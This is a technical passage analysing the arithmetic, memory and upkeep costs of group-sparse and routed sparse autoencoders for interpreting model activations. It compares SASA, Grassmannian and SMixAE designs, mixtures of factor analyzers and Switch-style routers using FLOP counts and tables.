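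Groups appear to replace fewer atoms in real models. For Mistral-7B, the SASA paper identified 77 atoms of a published flat autoencoder that respond to the names of months, and eight SASA groups with 64 atoms in total. These counts are close even though the flat dictionary was twice as wide. However, the grouped representation was more concentrated. Two groups supplied 67% of the selected groups' total activity, while the 12 main flat atoms supplied 28% of the selected flat atoms' total.

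*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* compares groups of three with flat atoms at about equal width, with 63 active atoms in both designs. Redirecting a robot arm to a different object by editing the model's representation of the object's name took 2.15 groups or 3.5 flat atoms on average. Edits to image patches took 20.4 groups or 36 flat atoms, and edits at a late layer took about one of either. By this measure, a group of three replaced between one and two flat atoms. Steering may use only part of a concept, though, so this could understate what a group holds.

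### The preferred group size

The encoder computes b scores for every group, so unused dimensions take as much compute as used ones. Fel and colleagues compared group sizes by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a chosen accuracy. The count includes which groups are active, their scores, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Grouping greatly reduces the bits needed to specify what is active. By calculation, specifying 20 of 4,096 groups takes about 180 bits, while specifying 120 of 24,576 atoms takes about 1,090.

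On DINOv3, description length was shortest with groups of two to four atoms for the Grassmannian variant and one to three for the vanilla variant. When Fel and colleagues allowed groups of up to 16 atoms, the average group still used only two to four dimensions substantially, but the encoder computes all 16 scores. Description length does not include that arithmetic, so the group size that needs the least compute could be smaller than the one with the shortest description length.

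The best group size also fell as the number of groups rose from 4,096 to 32,768. Fel and colleagues trust the direction of this trend more than any particular value, because the differences in bits were small. If the trend continued to millions of groups, the best size would approach one atom, and grouping would help little.

Groups of different sizes could avoid some of the waste. *A Deeper Analysis* tried 128 single atoms, 38 pairs and 90 triples in place of 256 triples, which would cut the projection's arithmetic by 38%. Training did not match features to groups of the right size. When groups were ranked by plain length, most of those selected were triples. Dividing each length by the square root of the group's size favoured single atoms instead. A penalty on size and a learned threshold also failed. A correct assignment would have given a lower loss, but a feature that settled in the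 wrong group early in training stayed there.

### Results at equal arithmetic

The SASA experiments on GPT-2 small hold the number of atoms and the number of active atoms fixed, so the grouped and flat designs do almost the same arithmetic. Reconstruction is scored by how well the language model predicts the next token from the reconstructed activation, on a scale where the original activation scores 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. With 24,576 atoms and 120 active, SASA scored 98.7% and flat top-k 99.6%, so SASA's shortfall from 100% was about three times as large.

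In return, SASA represented families of related concepts more coherently. Absorption occurs when a concept's main atoms are inactive or weak on some inputs because other atoms represent it there. Across ten families, such as weekdays, colours and countries, mean absorption was 23.9% with SASA and 52.7% with flat top-k. A classifier limited to six atoms per family identified the specific member, such as the weekday, 86.2% of the time with SASA and 68.9% with the best flat design. However, automatically written explanations predicted the activity of flat atoms slightly better than that of SASA groups.

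A second set of runs, with 12,288 atoms and 120 active, varied the group size.

| Group size b | Groups to rank | Prediction score | Family absorption | Member identified, up to 24 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat top-k) | 12,288 | 99.5% | 49.7% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 6,144 | 99.0% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 98.8% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 2,048 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 1,536 | 98.4% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

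Reconstruction gets worse as groups grow, because a larger group uses active atoms on directions that a particular activation may not need. The absorption figures are less stable. With 240 active atoms, groups of eight had an absorption of 50.5% instead of 5.1%. On a separate test of whether atoms represent a word's first letter consistently, SASA beat flat top-k with 24,576 atoms but not with 12,288. The training setups also differed slightly, since SASA normalized its inputs and gradually increased the learning rate, and the flat baselines did neither.

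SASA with 24,576 atoms used twice the encoder compute of flat top-k with 12,288, but still reconstructed less accurately. Activating more atoms helped more than adding atoms. With 12,288 atoms in total, SASA needed 240 active atoms to match a flat autoencoder with 60. The extra decoding adds only about 1.5% to the FLOPs. In training on an H100, however, a dense decoder would be faster than a sparse kernel at 240 active atoms, since the two are equally fast at about 42 for this width.

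For a dictionary of moderate width, producing the activations may take more compute than the encoder. The SASA paper reports that, with 32,768 atoms, producing activations from Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as the autoencoder's forward and backward passes. That timing covers the whole language model, but activations from layer 8 require only the first quarter of it, and running only that quarter would lower the ratio to about six. If the autoencoder's training time is proportional to its width, it would then exceed the time spent producing activations at around 200,000 atoms.

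### Costlier selection rules

Some selection rules add very little computation. The robot study multiplies each group's length by the size of its decoder block, because otherwise a group could be selected just for having large scores and small decoder directions. This takes one multiplication per group. The study also ranks groups across a whole batch during training and replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold afterwards.

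Tournament Top-K, from *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, takes more compute than plain group top-k. It addresses a weakness of the plain method, which can split one concept between two groups. On the toy data, this happened even with twice as many groups as concepts. Changing the number of groups did not prevent the splitting, and raising s made it worse.

The rule goes through the groups from the longest score vector to the shortest and stops after accepting s groups. It accepts a group unless the group's overlap with one already accepted is greater than 0.1, in which case it skips the new group and records a win for the accepted one. If the overlap between two groups ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins takes precedence in all later comparisons between them. The 0.1 threshold alone would be unreliable, because many groups overlap early in training before they come to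 represent different concepts. For the same reason, the rule starts only after about 16 passes through the data.

If the rule skips no groups, it makes s(s − 1)/2 comparisons per activation, which is 6 for the toy setting of s = 4 and 2,016 for s = 64. Each skipped group adds at most s − 1 more. The comparisons must also run in order because each decision depends on the groups already accepted, so a GPU can process many activations in parallel but not the decisions within one activation.

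The number of FLOPs needed to compare two groups depends on how the program computes their overlap. The paper describes its measure only in words, as a comparison of the directions that the groups actually use, and gives no formula, storage scheme or timing. A simpler measure, which the paper plots elsewhere, sums the squared dot products between the two groups' decoder directions and takes about 2b²d FLOPs per pair. With d = 768, groups of three and s = 64, computing it from scratch for 2,016 pairs would take 28 million FLOPs per activation. Projecting onto all 8,192 groups of three takes 38 million.

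A stored table would avoid the repeated work, but it needs G² entries. With 8,192 groups, that is 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each. With 2²² groups (about 4.2 million), it is 1.8 × 10¹³ entries, or 35 terabytes. Storing each pair once halves these figures. Filling the whole table takes about 2M²d FLOPs, as many as encoding M activations, and the table goes out of date at every training step because the directions change. For 8,192 groups of three and batches of 8,192 activations, refreshing it at every step would take three times as many FLOPs as the encoder's forward pass. At large widths, a program would have to store only the pairs that are candidates for selection, or refresh the table rarely.

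On toy data with correlated concepts, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90. The default toy dictionary has only 256 groups, so a full table would have 65,536 entries. The same paper's dictionary of 8,192 groups, trained on real activations from two vision models, used plain group top-k instead.

Greedy selection takes even more compute. Block orthogonal matching pursuit, an older method that Fel and colleagues and the SASA paper both discuss, selects one group at a time, subtracts what the selected groups explain, and scores every group again on the remainder. A direct implementation needs s full projections to select s groups. For the SASA autoencoder on GPT-2, that is about 755 million FLOPs per activation instead of 38 million. The method provably finds the right groups if the dictionary is known and its groups are close enough to perpendicular.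 On Fel and colleagues' toy data, it could do little better than a single pass, because even a decoder given the true subspaces reached only 0.99.

### Screening groups before projection

To avoid projecting onto every group, an encoder would have to rule out most of them using less information. It could give each group a single summary direction, score those first, and compute all b scores only for a shortlist. With SASA's 4,096 groups of six and a shortlist of 400, the two stages would take about 10 million FLOPs instead of 38 million. But one direction cannot represent a whole subspace. Suppose a group contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and its summary direction lies halfway between them. The activation (5, −5, 0) has a projection of length 7.1 onto the group but a summary score of zero, so the first stage would discard a group that fits the activation perfectly. If a concept's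 activations form a circle around the origin, any single summary direction in the circle's plane gives a score of zero at two points on the circle.

Computing only some of a group's b scores is not enough to rule the group out, because the remaining scores could be large. The partial sum of squares can only show that a group is long enough to be selected. Screening with a summary direction would be more reliable for groups whose activations mostly point the same way, because that direction could then detect nearly all of them.

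## Memory and upkeep of per-group projections

A group-sparse dictionary with G groups of b atoms stores as many weights as a flat dictionary of M = Gb atoms. Memory differs more among group-sparse designs, because some reuse the decoder as the encoder and others add a layer inside each group. Several designs also include regular maintenance during training, such as keeping the directions in a group perpendicular.

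### What training keeps in memory

Each of the G groups has b encoder rows and b decoder directions of d numbers each, so the dictionary has 2Gbd weights. Offsets add Gb numbers, and the learned thresholds of the group lasso variant add G. Training also needs a gradient for every weight and, with the Adam optimizer that Fel and colleagues use, two running averages per weight. At four bytes per number, the weights, gradients and averages take 16 bytes per weight, or 32Gbd bytes in total. A batch of T activations adds TGb pre-activations and TG group lengths.

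The Grassmannian variant reuses its decoder as the encoder, so it stores Gbd weights instead of 2Gbd. This also halves the memory for gradients and running averages, because the encoder and decoder share one gradient array. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, since the variant still multiplies by the shared matrix once to encode and again to decode.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 autoencoders on DINOv3 activations, with d = 768 and batches of 8,192. They skipped any dictionary with more than 160,000 atoms, so groups had at most four atoms at the largest G, 32,768. The table gives calculated sizes for the resulting dictionary of 131,072 atoms, at four bytes per number.

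| Stored item | Vanilla (gigabytes) | Grassmannian (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Gradients | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Adam's running averages | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Pre-activations | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Group lengths | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Total | 8.6 | 7.0 |

Sharing the weights reduces total memory by only 19%, because the pre-activations take up at least half of it. A program that decodes with dense products also stores the scores after selection and their gradient. Each is as large as the pre-activations, so the vanilla total rises to about 17 gigabytes. Sparse kernels replace both arrays with short tables. With 32 active groups, the table of indices and scores takes about 5 megabytes.

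The pre-activations take 4TGb bytes, and the weights, gradients and running averages take 32Gbd bytes. These are equal when T = 8d, whatever the width, which for d = 768 is a batch of 6,144 tokens. Autoencoders for models with larger d usually train on batches smaller than 8d, so their weights, gradients and running averages take more memory than their pre-activations. For example, the SASA paper's Mistral-7B autoencoder has d = 4,096 and 4,096 groups of eight atoms, and trained on batches of 4,096 tokens. By this count, its weights, gradients and running averages take 4.3 gigabytes and its pre-activations take 0.5. SASA learns a separate encoder, but sharing the encoder's weights with the decoder would cut the total for this dictionary by about 44%.

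Sharing weights also saves some time in training. Adam moves 28 bytes per weight at every step, which for the vanilla dictionary above takes 1.7 milliseconds at an H100's peak bandwidth, the same time as the encoder's forward pass at peak arithmetic rate. The Grassmannian variant halves the time for Adam's update. Sharing saves almost no time when a researcher monitors a model one token at a time, because the encoder has to read all Gbd numbers in either variant, which takes about 60 microseconds at two bytes per number.

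Groups store more directions than they use. Fel and colleagues divided each group's effective rank, a measure of how many directions its scores use, by the group size b. At b = 16, the ratio was between 0.6 and 0.66 for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants but about 0.17 for group lasso. By this measure, a group lasso dictionary at this size stores about six times as many directions as it uses.

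### Keeping the directions perpendicular

A shared encoder gives the best reconstruction within a group only if the group's directions are perpendicular and have length 1. In the six-atom example, the third group has the directions (0, 0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), whose dot product is −0.48. Using these directions to both encode and decode (4, 6, 2) gives a squared error of 24.2, even though the plane they span contains a better approximation.

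QR decomposition finds perpendicular directions that span the same plane. It keeps the first direction, subtracts the overlap from the second to get (0.8, 0.288, 0.216), and rescales the result to (0.91, 0.33, 0.25). The scores become 2 and 6.1, and the squared error falls to 14.7.

Gradient updates gradually push the directions out of alignment again, but Fel and colleagues found that a QR decomposition of every group once every 20 steps is enough. A standard QR routine takes about 4b²d FLOPs per group, including writing out the new directions. For the dictionary above, that is 49,000 FLOPs per group and 1.6 billion in total. The encoder's forward passes in the same 20 steps take 33 trillion FLOPs, so re-projection adds about 0.005%. In general, the ratio is b/(10T), which does not depend on d or the number of groups.

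The running time could be far less favourable. A QR routine handles directions in order, and must sum over d numbers for each one before correcting the next. A matrix of four directions gives a GPU too little work to keep its arithmetic units busy, and starting each decomposition separately adds a fixed delay. If each of the 32,768 decompositions took 10 microseconds, running them one after another would take 0.33 seconds. The 20 training steps between re-projections would take about half as long, 0.17 seconds, with dense products at peak rates.

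Processing all the groups in one batch avoids most of this delay. Each group's directions occupy about 12 kilobytes, which fits in a GPU's on-chip memory, so a well-written routine could read and write every group once in about 0.24 milliseconds. Another method computes the b × b table of dot products within each group, factors it, and multiplies the directions by the inverse of the factor. Almost all of this work is batched matrix products, which GPUs perform efficiently. The method loses accuracy when directions are nearly parallel, but frequent re-projection keeps them from getting that close.

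A QR routine may also reverse the sign of a direction. This does not change the reconstruction, because the shared encoder reverses too. But Adam's running average of that direction's gradients then points the wrong way until new gradients replace it. A program can prevent this by choosing signs that keep each new direction pointing the same way as the old one.

The other variants need less computation. The vanilla variant limits the overall size of each group's decoder block, and SASA rescales every decoder direction to length 1. Each operation takes about three FLOPs per decoder weight per step.

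### Penalising unused dimensions

SASA discourages a group from using more dimensions than its concept needs, but does not force the group's directions to be perpendicular. The product P_g = D_g W_g of a group's decoder and encoder weights maps an activation to the group's part of the reconstruction. The singular values of P_g measure how strongly it passes on each of up to b perpendicular directions. SASA adds their sum, the nuclear norm, to the loss, which pushes weak directions towards zero.

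The training algorithm in the SASA paper adds the nuclear norms of all G groups to the loss once per batch, whether or not the batch activated them. The paper proposes evaluating them together through the identity

‖P_g‖_* = tr((P_gᵀ P_g)^(1/2))

Computing this as written would take a lot of memory and compute, because each P_g is a d × d matrix. For the GPT-2 autoencoder with 4,096 groups of six, storing every P_g would take 9.7 gigabytes. Computing every P_gᵀP_g would take 24 times as many FLOPs as encoding a batch of 4,096 activations, not counting the square roots. For the Mistral autoencoder, the products would take 275 gigabytes. The paper's experiments ran on a single 80-gigabyte A100, which could not have held all of these products at once.

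A program can get the same value from much smaller matrices. The nonzero eigenvalues of P_gᵀP_g are also the eigenvalues of (D_gᵀD_g)(W_gW_gᵀ), which is only b × b. Computing the two factors takes 4b²d FLOPs per group, and computing their gradients takes about the same number. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, this adds about 0.6% to the encoder's forward pass. Gradients computed through the d × d matrix are also unreliable, because at least d − b of its eigenvalues are always zero, where the slope of the square root is infinite. The b × b matrix has this problem only if a group loses a dimension completely. The b × b method still requires thousands of small eigenvalue calculations at every step, so, as with QR, its running time depends on how well the program batches them.

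Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would be a less compute-intensive substitute. The SASA paper notes that the nuclear norm of P_g equals half the sum of the squared entries of D_g and W_g, minimized over all pairs whose product is P_g. But SASA resets every decoder direction to length 1, so weight decay could shrink only the encoder. The encoder alone also determines which groups have the longest score vectors, so two pairs with the same product can lead to different groups being selected.

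On synthetic data with known features, the penalty reduced the effective rank of groups that represented a one-dimensional feature from 7.1 to 4.2, but left it at 7.9 for eight-dimensional features. Even with the penalty, groups for one-dimensional features used about four times as many dimensions as necessary. The penalty saves no memory during training, because every group keeps all b encoder rows and decoder directions. A researcher could remove the weak directions afterwards, which would leave groups of unequal size.

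Reviving dead atoms takes more arithmetic than any of this upkeep, unless a program uses the d × d matrices. SASA applies Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss to up to 384 dead atoms per activation on GPT-2 and 256 on Mistral. It counts an atom as dead after 100 or 1,000 inactive steps. Fel and colleagues instead apply the loss to the s groups that came closest to being selected. With 32 active groups of four, this adds 0.4% to the encoder's forward pass. They also initialize the vanilla encoder as a scaled transpose of the decoder, which prevents most dead groups without adding computation during training.

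The table compares the calculated arithmetic with the encoder's forward passes over the same steps. The QR example uses the 32,768-group dictionary, and the other rows use SASA on GPT-2.

| Extra work | How often | Ratio to encoder arithmetic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR re-projection | every 20 steps | b/(10T) | 0.005% |
| Rescaling decoder directions | every step | 1.5/T | 0.04% |
| Nuclear norm, b × b matrices | every step | 4b/T | 0.6% |
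| Nuclear norm, d × d matrices | every step | at least d²/(bT) | 2,400% |
| Auxiliary loss on 384 dead atoms | while enough atoms are dead | 4 × 384/M | 6% |

### SMixAE and the cost of an expanded space

SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 to find curved concept structures in language models, puts an extra layer inside each group. These groups are called experts, but SMixAE has no router and computes all of them before selecting any, so in terms of compute they are groups.

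In SMixAE, as Fel and colleagues describe it, a first matrix maps the activation to a much larger space, and a LeakyReLU function shrinks the negative entries. SMixAE divides the result into G experts of h entries each, and a second matrix reduces each expert's entries to a bottleneck of b numbers. SMixAE then selects the experts with the longest bottleneck vectors across the whole batch. To decode, it expands each selected bottleneck back to h entries and maps those to the d entries of the reconstruction.

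The first matrix takes 2Ghd FLOPs per activation and the bottlenecks take 2Ghb, so the encoder takes

2Gh(d + b)

compared with 2Gbd for an ordinary group encoder. When b is much smaller than d, the ratio is about h/b. The number of weights grows by the same factor if the decoder mirrors the encoder. Fel and colleagues call the final decoder matrix shared, which presumably means one matrix for the whole expanded space. If every expert used the same h × d matrix, all reconstructions would lie in the span of the same h directions.

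If each expert had 16 entries and a bottleneck of four, with G = 32,768 and d = 768 as before, the encoder would take 810 million FLOPs per activation instead of 201 million. Weights, gradients and running averages would take 13 gigabytes instead of 3.2. For a batch of 8,192, the expanded entries would take 17 gigabytes, compared with 4.3 for ordinary pre-activations. A program could avoid most of that 17 gigabytes by computing the experts in chunks, keeping only the bottlenecks, and recomputing the expanded entries of the selected experts for the backward pass.

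The encoder needs the expanded space only because of the LeakyReLU. Without it, each expert's two encoder matrices multiply out to a single b × d matrix, as in an ordinary group encoder, and the two decoder matrices combine in the same way. On Fel and colleagues' toy data, where the factors add together, the best group in SMixAE reconstructed 0.71 of a factor's variance on average, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for their own variants. Removing the LeakyReLU and selecting experts separately for each activation raised the score to 0.85.

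The modified version can represent the same maps as the vanilla variant if h is at least b, so its lower score probably comes from how it trains. After training, a researcher could multiply its matrices together and store only 2Gbd weights. On this data, the expanded space increased the compute without improving recovery. Francel had already noted SMixAE's poor results on this kind of data, and a nonlinear encoder might be more useful where concepts do not simply add.

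### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers is an older statistical model that also uses small subspaces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), by Shafran and colleagues, applies it to language model activations. The model describes the activations as a set of overlapping clouds, called components. Each component c has a centre μ_c, a weight π_c that reflects how common it is, and a matrix L_c of q directions, called loadings, along which the cloud extends. It models an activation as

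x = μ_c + L_c z + noise

where z holds q coordinates. For each activation, the model calculates how likely every component was to produce it, and normalises the results into responsibilities that sum to 1.

In principle, the likelihood uses a d × d covariance matrix for each component. With 9,000 components and d = 768, these matrices would take 21 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A standard matrix identity replaces them with a projection onto q directions and one dot product involving the centre. Evaluating a component takes about 2(q + 1)d FLOPs if all components share the same noise levels, or 2(q + 2)d if each has its own. A mixture therefore needs about as much encoder arithmetic as a flat dictionary with q + 1 or q + 2 atoms per component.

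*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, trained a mixture with 9,000 components on activations from every token of the Pile, a large text collection. If each component had ten loadings and all components shared the same noise levels, scoring one activation would take as much arithmetic as running a flat encoder with 99,000 atoms. To find the component for a concept, the benchmark averages each component's responsibility over examples with the concept and subtracts its average over examples without it, so it must evaluate all 9,000 components for every example.

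Storage is closer to that of a shared encoder. Encoding and decoding use the same loadings, so a component needs (q + 1)d numbers plus its noise levels, although a program that stores the transformed projections for speed needs another qd. During training, every component has some responsibility for every activation, so an exact gradient involves all of them and sparse kernels cannot skip any part of the backward pass. After training, a program can keep only the most likely component for each activation. Fel and colleagues found that this made the description of an activation much shorter without much loss in reconstruction. Keeping one component reduces the compute for decoding but not for encoding.

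A mixture also needs more components to represent combinations. Its reconstruction is a weighted average of the components' reconstructions, so it cannot add two concepts unless one component covers both. Fel and colleagues' toy data allows about 10.7 million combinations of four factors out of 128. A group-sparse autoencoder can represent all of them with 128 groups, while a mixture would need one component per combination to represent them exactly. The mixture recovered only 0.38 of the variance per factor, and its total reconstruction levelled off near 0.47.

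Fel and colleagues raised the recovery to 0.88 by keeping the learned subspaces but decoding them as a sum. For each activation, they selected the best-fitting subspaces and solved for the coordinates in all of them jointly by least squares. With s subspaces of q directions, a direct solution takes about (sq)²d + (sq)³/3 FLOPs per activation. For 20 subspaces of six directions at d = 768, this is about 12 million FLOPs, compared with 184,000 for an ordinary group decoder. Each activation has its own set of subspaces, so the GPU again has to solve many small problems.

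The least-squares step can take more arithmetic than scoring when the subspaces are larger. The SASA paper divided GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters, found 16 main directions in each, and reconstructed each activation from the combined span of up to 16 clusters. This captured 84.0% of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5% for the 256 main directions of the whole dataset. Scoring an activation by projecting it onto all the clusters takes about 6 million FLOPs, but a direct least-squares solution for 16 of them takes about 56 million.

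Sharing loadings between components would reduce storage and scoring compute. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) states that an ordinary mixture's parameter count is proportional to the number of components times d times q. Its deep version divides each component into several smaller ones, defined in that component's q coordinates instead of all d dimensions. With d = 768, an ordinary mixture of 9,000 components with ten loadings each has about 69 million loadings. A deep mixture with 900 main components, each divided into ten smaller ones with five loadings, has about 7.4 million. But the ten smaller components within each main component must lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace, so the saving is useful only if the concepts cluster that way.

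## Learned routers: how experts are chosen and what the choice costs

A mixture of factor analyzers has to evaluate every component in full before it can assign an activation to one of them. A learned router assigns the activation to experts first, so the model doesn't have to score most atoms. The router also takes compute, and at the number of experts that minimizes total scoring compute, it uses exactly as much as scoring the remaining atoms.

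### The Switch algorithm

Mudide and colleagues adapted their router from a language-model design that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) introduced in *Switch Transformers*. The Switch autoencoder processes each activation x in five steps.

1. Subtract the router's own learned offset, b, and multiply by the router's N rows to get one score per expert: h = W_r (x − b).
2. Turn the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, using the softmax function: p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j).
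3. Select the expert i with the highest probability.
4. Subtract the autoencoder's offset c, score the M/N atoms of that expert, and keep the k largest scores.
5. Decode them, multiply the result by p_i, and add c back.

The reconstruction is

x̂ = p_i W_dec,i TopK(W_enc,i (x − c)) + c

Suppose each pair of atoms in the six-atom example is an expert, and the router gives the three experts scores of 2, 0 and 1. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the first expert runs. It reconstructs (4, 6, 2) as (4, 6, 0), and multiplying by 0.67 shrinks this to (2.7, 4.0, 0). The squared error rises from 4 to 9.8. Training can undo the shrinkage by raising the expert's scores or by making the router more confident.

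Multiplying the output by p_i allows the router to be trained. Selection alone gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the router's weights usually leaves the same expert in first place. With the multiplication, the error depends smoothly on the router's scores. In the example, a larger p_1 would reduce the error, so a gradient step raises the first score and lowers the other two. Fedus and colleagues found that a router can learn with only one active expert, although earlier researchers had conjectured that it needed to compare at least two.

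The softmax has to cover all N experts. If it covered only the selected one, the probability would always be 1 and the router would get no gradient. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes this problem for designs that apply the softmax after selection. With all N experts covered, every activation sends a gradient to every row of the router during training. The router's weight gradient is therefore a dense product that takes 2Nd FLOPs, while the experts' gradients stay sparse.

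A router with linear scores also can't always send all of a concept's activations to one expert. The expert with the highest score for x − b has the lowest score for −(x − b), so an activation and its mirror image across b go to different experts unless all the scores tie. If a concept's activations surround b, at least two experts receive them, and each needs its own atoms for the concept. This is one source of feature duplication, in which several experts learn the same atom because each receives only some of the activations.

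### Keeping all the experts in use

Without intervention, a mixture tends to collapse onto a few experts and leave the others undertrained, as *RouterInterp* (2026) describes for language models. In an autoencoder, collapse wastes width. If one of 128 experts received every activation, the autoencoder would use only 192 of its 24,576 atoms, and the FLOP count would stay the same.

Mudide and colleagues use the load-balancing loss from *Switch Transformers*:

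L_aux = N Σ_i f_i P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of the batch sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. When both are uniform, the loss is 1. If the first of three experts received every activation, with an average probability of 0.8, the loss would be 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The gradient flows only through P_i, because f_i is computed from counts. It pushes each P_i down in proportion to f_i, so the busiest experts lose the most probability.

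The full training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α d L_aux

with α = 3. For GPT-2 small, the weight on L_aux is therefore 2,304. Fedus and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 after trying values from 0.1 down to 0.00001, but the two settings are not comparable. Theirs balances L_aux against a language model's prediction loss, and the autoencoder's balances it against a squared error summed over 768 numbers. Computing L_aux takes a few FLOPs per expert for each activation, compared with 2d per expert for the router's scores. Balance does not change the arithmetic, though it affects how well the work fits on hardware.

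The experts could instead choose the activations, with each expert taking its highest-scoring share of the batch. This would balance the load without an extra loss term. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) rejects this method for language models because it may leave some tokens without an expert. An autoencoder would reconstruct those tokens as only the offset c. The method also needs a batch to choose from, so it would not work for monitoring a model one token at a time.

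### Several experts with one top-k

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the algorithm to e experts per activation in a design called Scale SAE. The router selects the e experts with the highest probabilities, and each scores its own atoms. A single top-k then keeps the k highest of all eM/N scores, so one expert may supply most of the active atoms and another none. The decoder multiplies each expert's output by that expert's probability and adds the results.

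With e = 2 in the six-atom example, the router selects the first and third experts, whose atoms score 4, 6, 2 and 4.4. The top two are atoms 2 and 6, which the flat autoencoder also selects. The router's probabilities then scale atom 2 by 0.67 and atom 6 by 0.24. Because the atoms are ranked before this scaling, an atom from a low-probability expert can be among the k selected but contribute little to the reconstruction.

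Scale SAE's second component stretches each expert's encoder rows away from their average by a learned factor, 1 + ω. Stretching the weights directly takes about 4Md FLOPs per training step, whichever experts are active. Stretching each expert's scores around their average instead gives the same result for about four FLOPs per score, because the average row's score is the average of those scores. After training, a researcher can build the factor into the weights, so it adds no compute at inference.

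Xu and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 atoms on GPT-2, with 8 of 256, 4 of 128 or 2 of 64 experts active. All three settings score 768 atoms per activation. Their flat baseline, which they describe as strictly FLOP-matched, has 768 atoms and no router. The mixtures also score one router row per expert, so they do 33%, 17% or 8% more scoring than the baseline. In training with sparse kernels and k = 64, the mixture with 256 experts would take 50% more FLOPs than the baseline. The baseline is therefore not strictly FLOP-matched, though the advantage this gives the mixtures in comparisons of reconstruction error is modest.

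### The best number of experts

To encode one activation, a mixture computes N router scores and eM/N atom scores, each of which takes about 2d FLOPs. The number of rows is

N + eM/N

Adding experts lengthens the router and shortens each expert. The derivative with respect to N is 1 − eM/N², which is zero at

N = √(eM)

At this point the router has √(eM) rows and the selected experts together have another √(eM), for a total of 2√(eM). A flat encoder scores M rows, so the largest possible reduction is a factor of √(M/e)/2. For 24,576 atoms and one active expert, the best N is about 157 and the reduction is 78-fold. With eight active experts, the best N is about 443 and the reduction is 28-fold.

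Training shifts the balance because the router needs a dense weight gradient. The router takes 2N units of d FLOPs in the forward pass and another 2N for its gradient. The experts take 2eM/N to score their atoms, and the four sparse products take 8k as before. The total per activation is

4N + 2eM/N + 8k

which is lowest at N = √(eM/2), or about 111 experts here. These formulas leave out the gradients of the offsets, which a program computes once per batch. The table gives calculated values for M = 24,576, e = 1 and k = 64, compared with a flat autoencoder that also uses sparse kernels.

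| Experts | Atoms per expert | Rows scored | Router's share of rows | Saving in scoring | Saving in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,536 | 1,552 | 1% | 16-fold | 14-fold |
| 32 | 768 | 800 | 4% | 31-fold | 23-fold |
| 64 | 384 | 448 | 14% | 55-fold | 32-fold |
| 128 | 192 | 320 | 40% | 77-fold | 35-fold |
| 256 | 96 | 352 | 73% | 70-fold | 29-fold |

The training saving varies little between 64 and 256 experts, so a researcher can choose within that range for other reasons. With fewer experts, each activation has more atoms to choose from and each expert has more activations to learn from. In a batch of 8,192 activations, each expert receives an average of 128 if there are 64 experts and 32 if there are 256.

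For wider dictionaries, the formula gives a best N larger than anyone has tried in this setting. With 16.8 million atoms and one active expert, it is 4,096. *Slicing and Dicing* describes language models with 256, 512 or 1,024 total experts as very rare in the literature. Using 256 experts for the same dictionary would mean scoring 65,792 rows instead of 8,192. That is still 255 times fewer than a flat encoder scores, so most of the saving doesn't depend on reaching the best N.

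Reducing the compute used for scoring inside each expert also lowers the total. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a routed autoencoder still computes a dense projection within each selected expert. Their encoder, KronSAE, divides the atoms into heads. A head with m rows of one kind and n of another forms mn atoms, one for each pair, so with m = n = 4, eight rows produce 16 atoms. An atom's score is the square root of the product of its two rows' scores if both are positive, and zero otherwise.

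Kurochkin and colleagues combined this encoder with a Switch autoencoder of eight experts, and the combination reconstructed about as well as the ordinary version in most settings. For 16,384 atoms with m = n = 4, the calculated number of rows falls from 2,056 to 1,032, and the router is a tiny part of either figure. Because each expert has fewer rows, the best number of experts also falls, here by a factor of √2.

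### Whether the router's cost is negligible

Mudide and colleagues call the router's cost negligible and describe the reduction in FLOPs as up to 128-fold. That is true of the weights a program stores. The router accounts for between 0.002% and 0.3% of the parameters in their autoencoders. But a program uses the whole router for every activation and only one expert, so its share of the active parameters is far larger. Their appendix counts these as

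dN + 2Md/N

where the first term is the router and the second is one expert's encoder and decoder. With M = 24,576 and N = 128, this comes to 128d + 384d = 512d. The router holds a quarter of the active parameters. A flat autoencoder has 49,152d, so the paper's own formula gives a 96-fold reduction instead of 128-fold.

Even the 96-fold saving applies only if both designs use dense products throughout. The table shows how the calculated saving depends on what is counted, for N = 128, e = 1 and k = 64. The first three rows count weights and the last three count FLOPs, all in units of d.

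| Quantity | Flat | Mixture | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active weights, without the router | 49,152 | 384 | 128-fold |
| Active weights, with the router | 49,152 | 512 | 96-fold |
| Weights used for scoring | 24,576 | 320 | 77-fold |
| Forward pass, sparse decoder | 49,280 | 768 | 64-fold |
| Training step, sparse kernels | 49,664 | 1,408 | 35-fold |
| Training step, dense products inside the expert | 49,664 | 2,432 | 20-fold |

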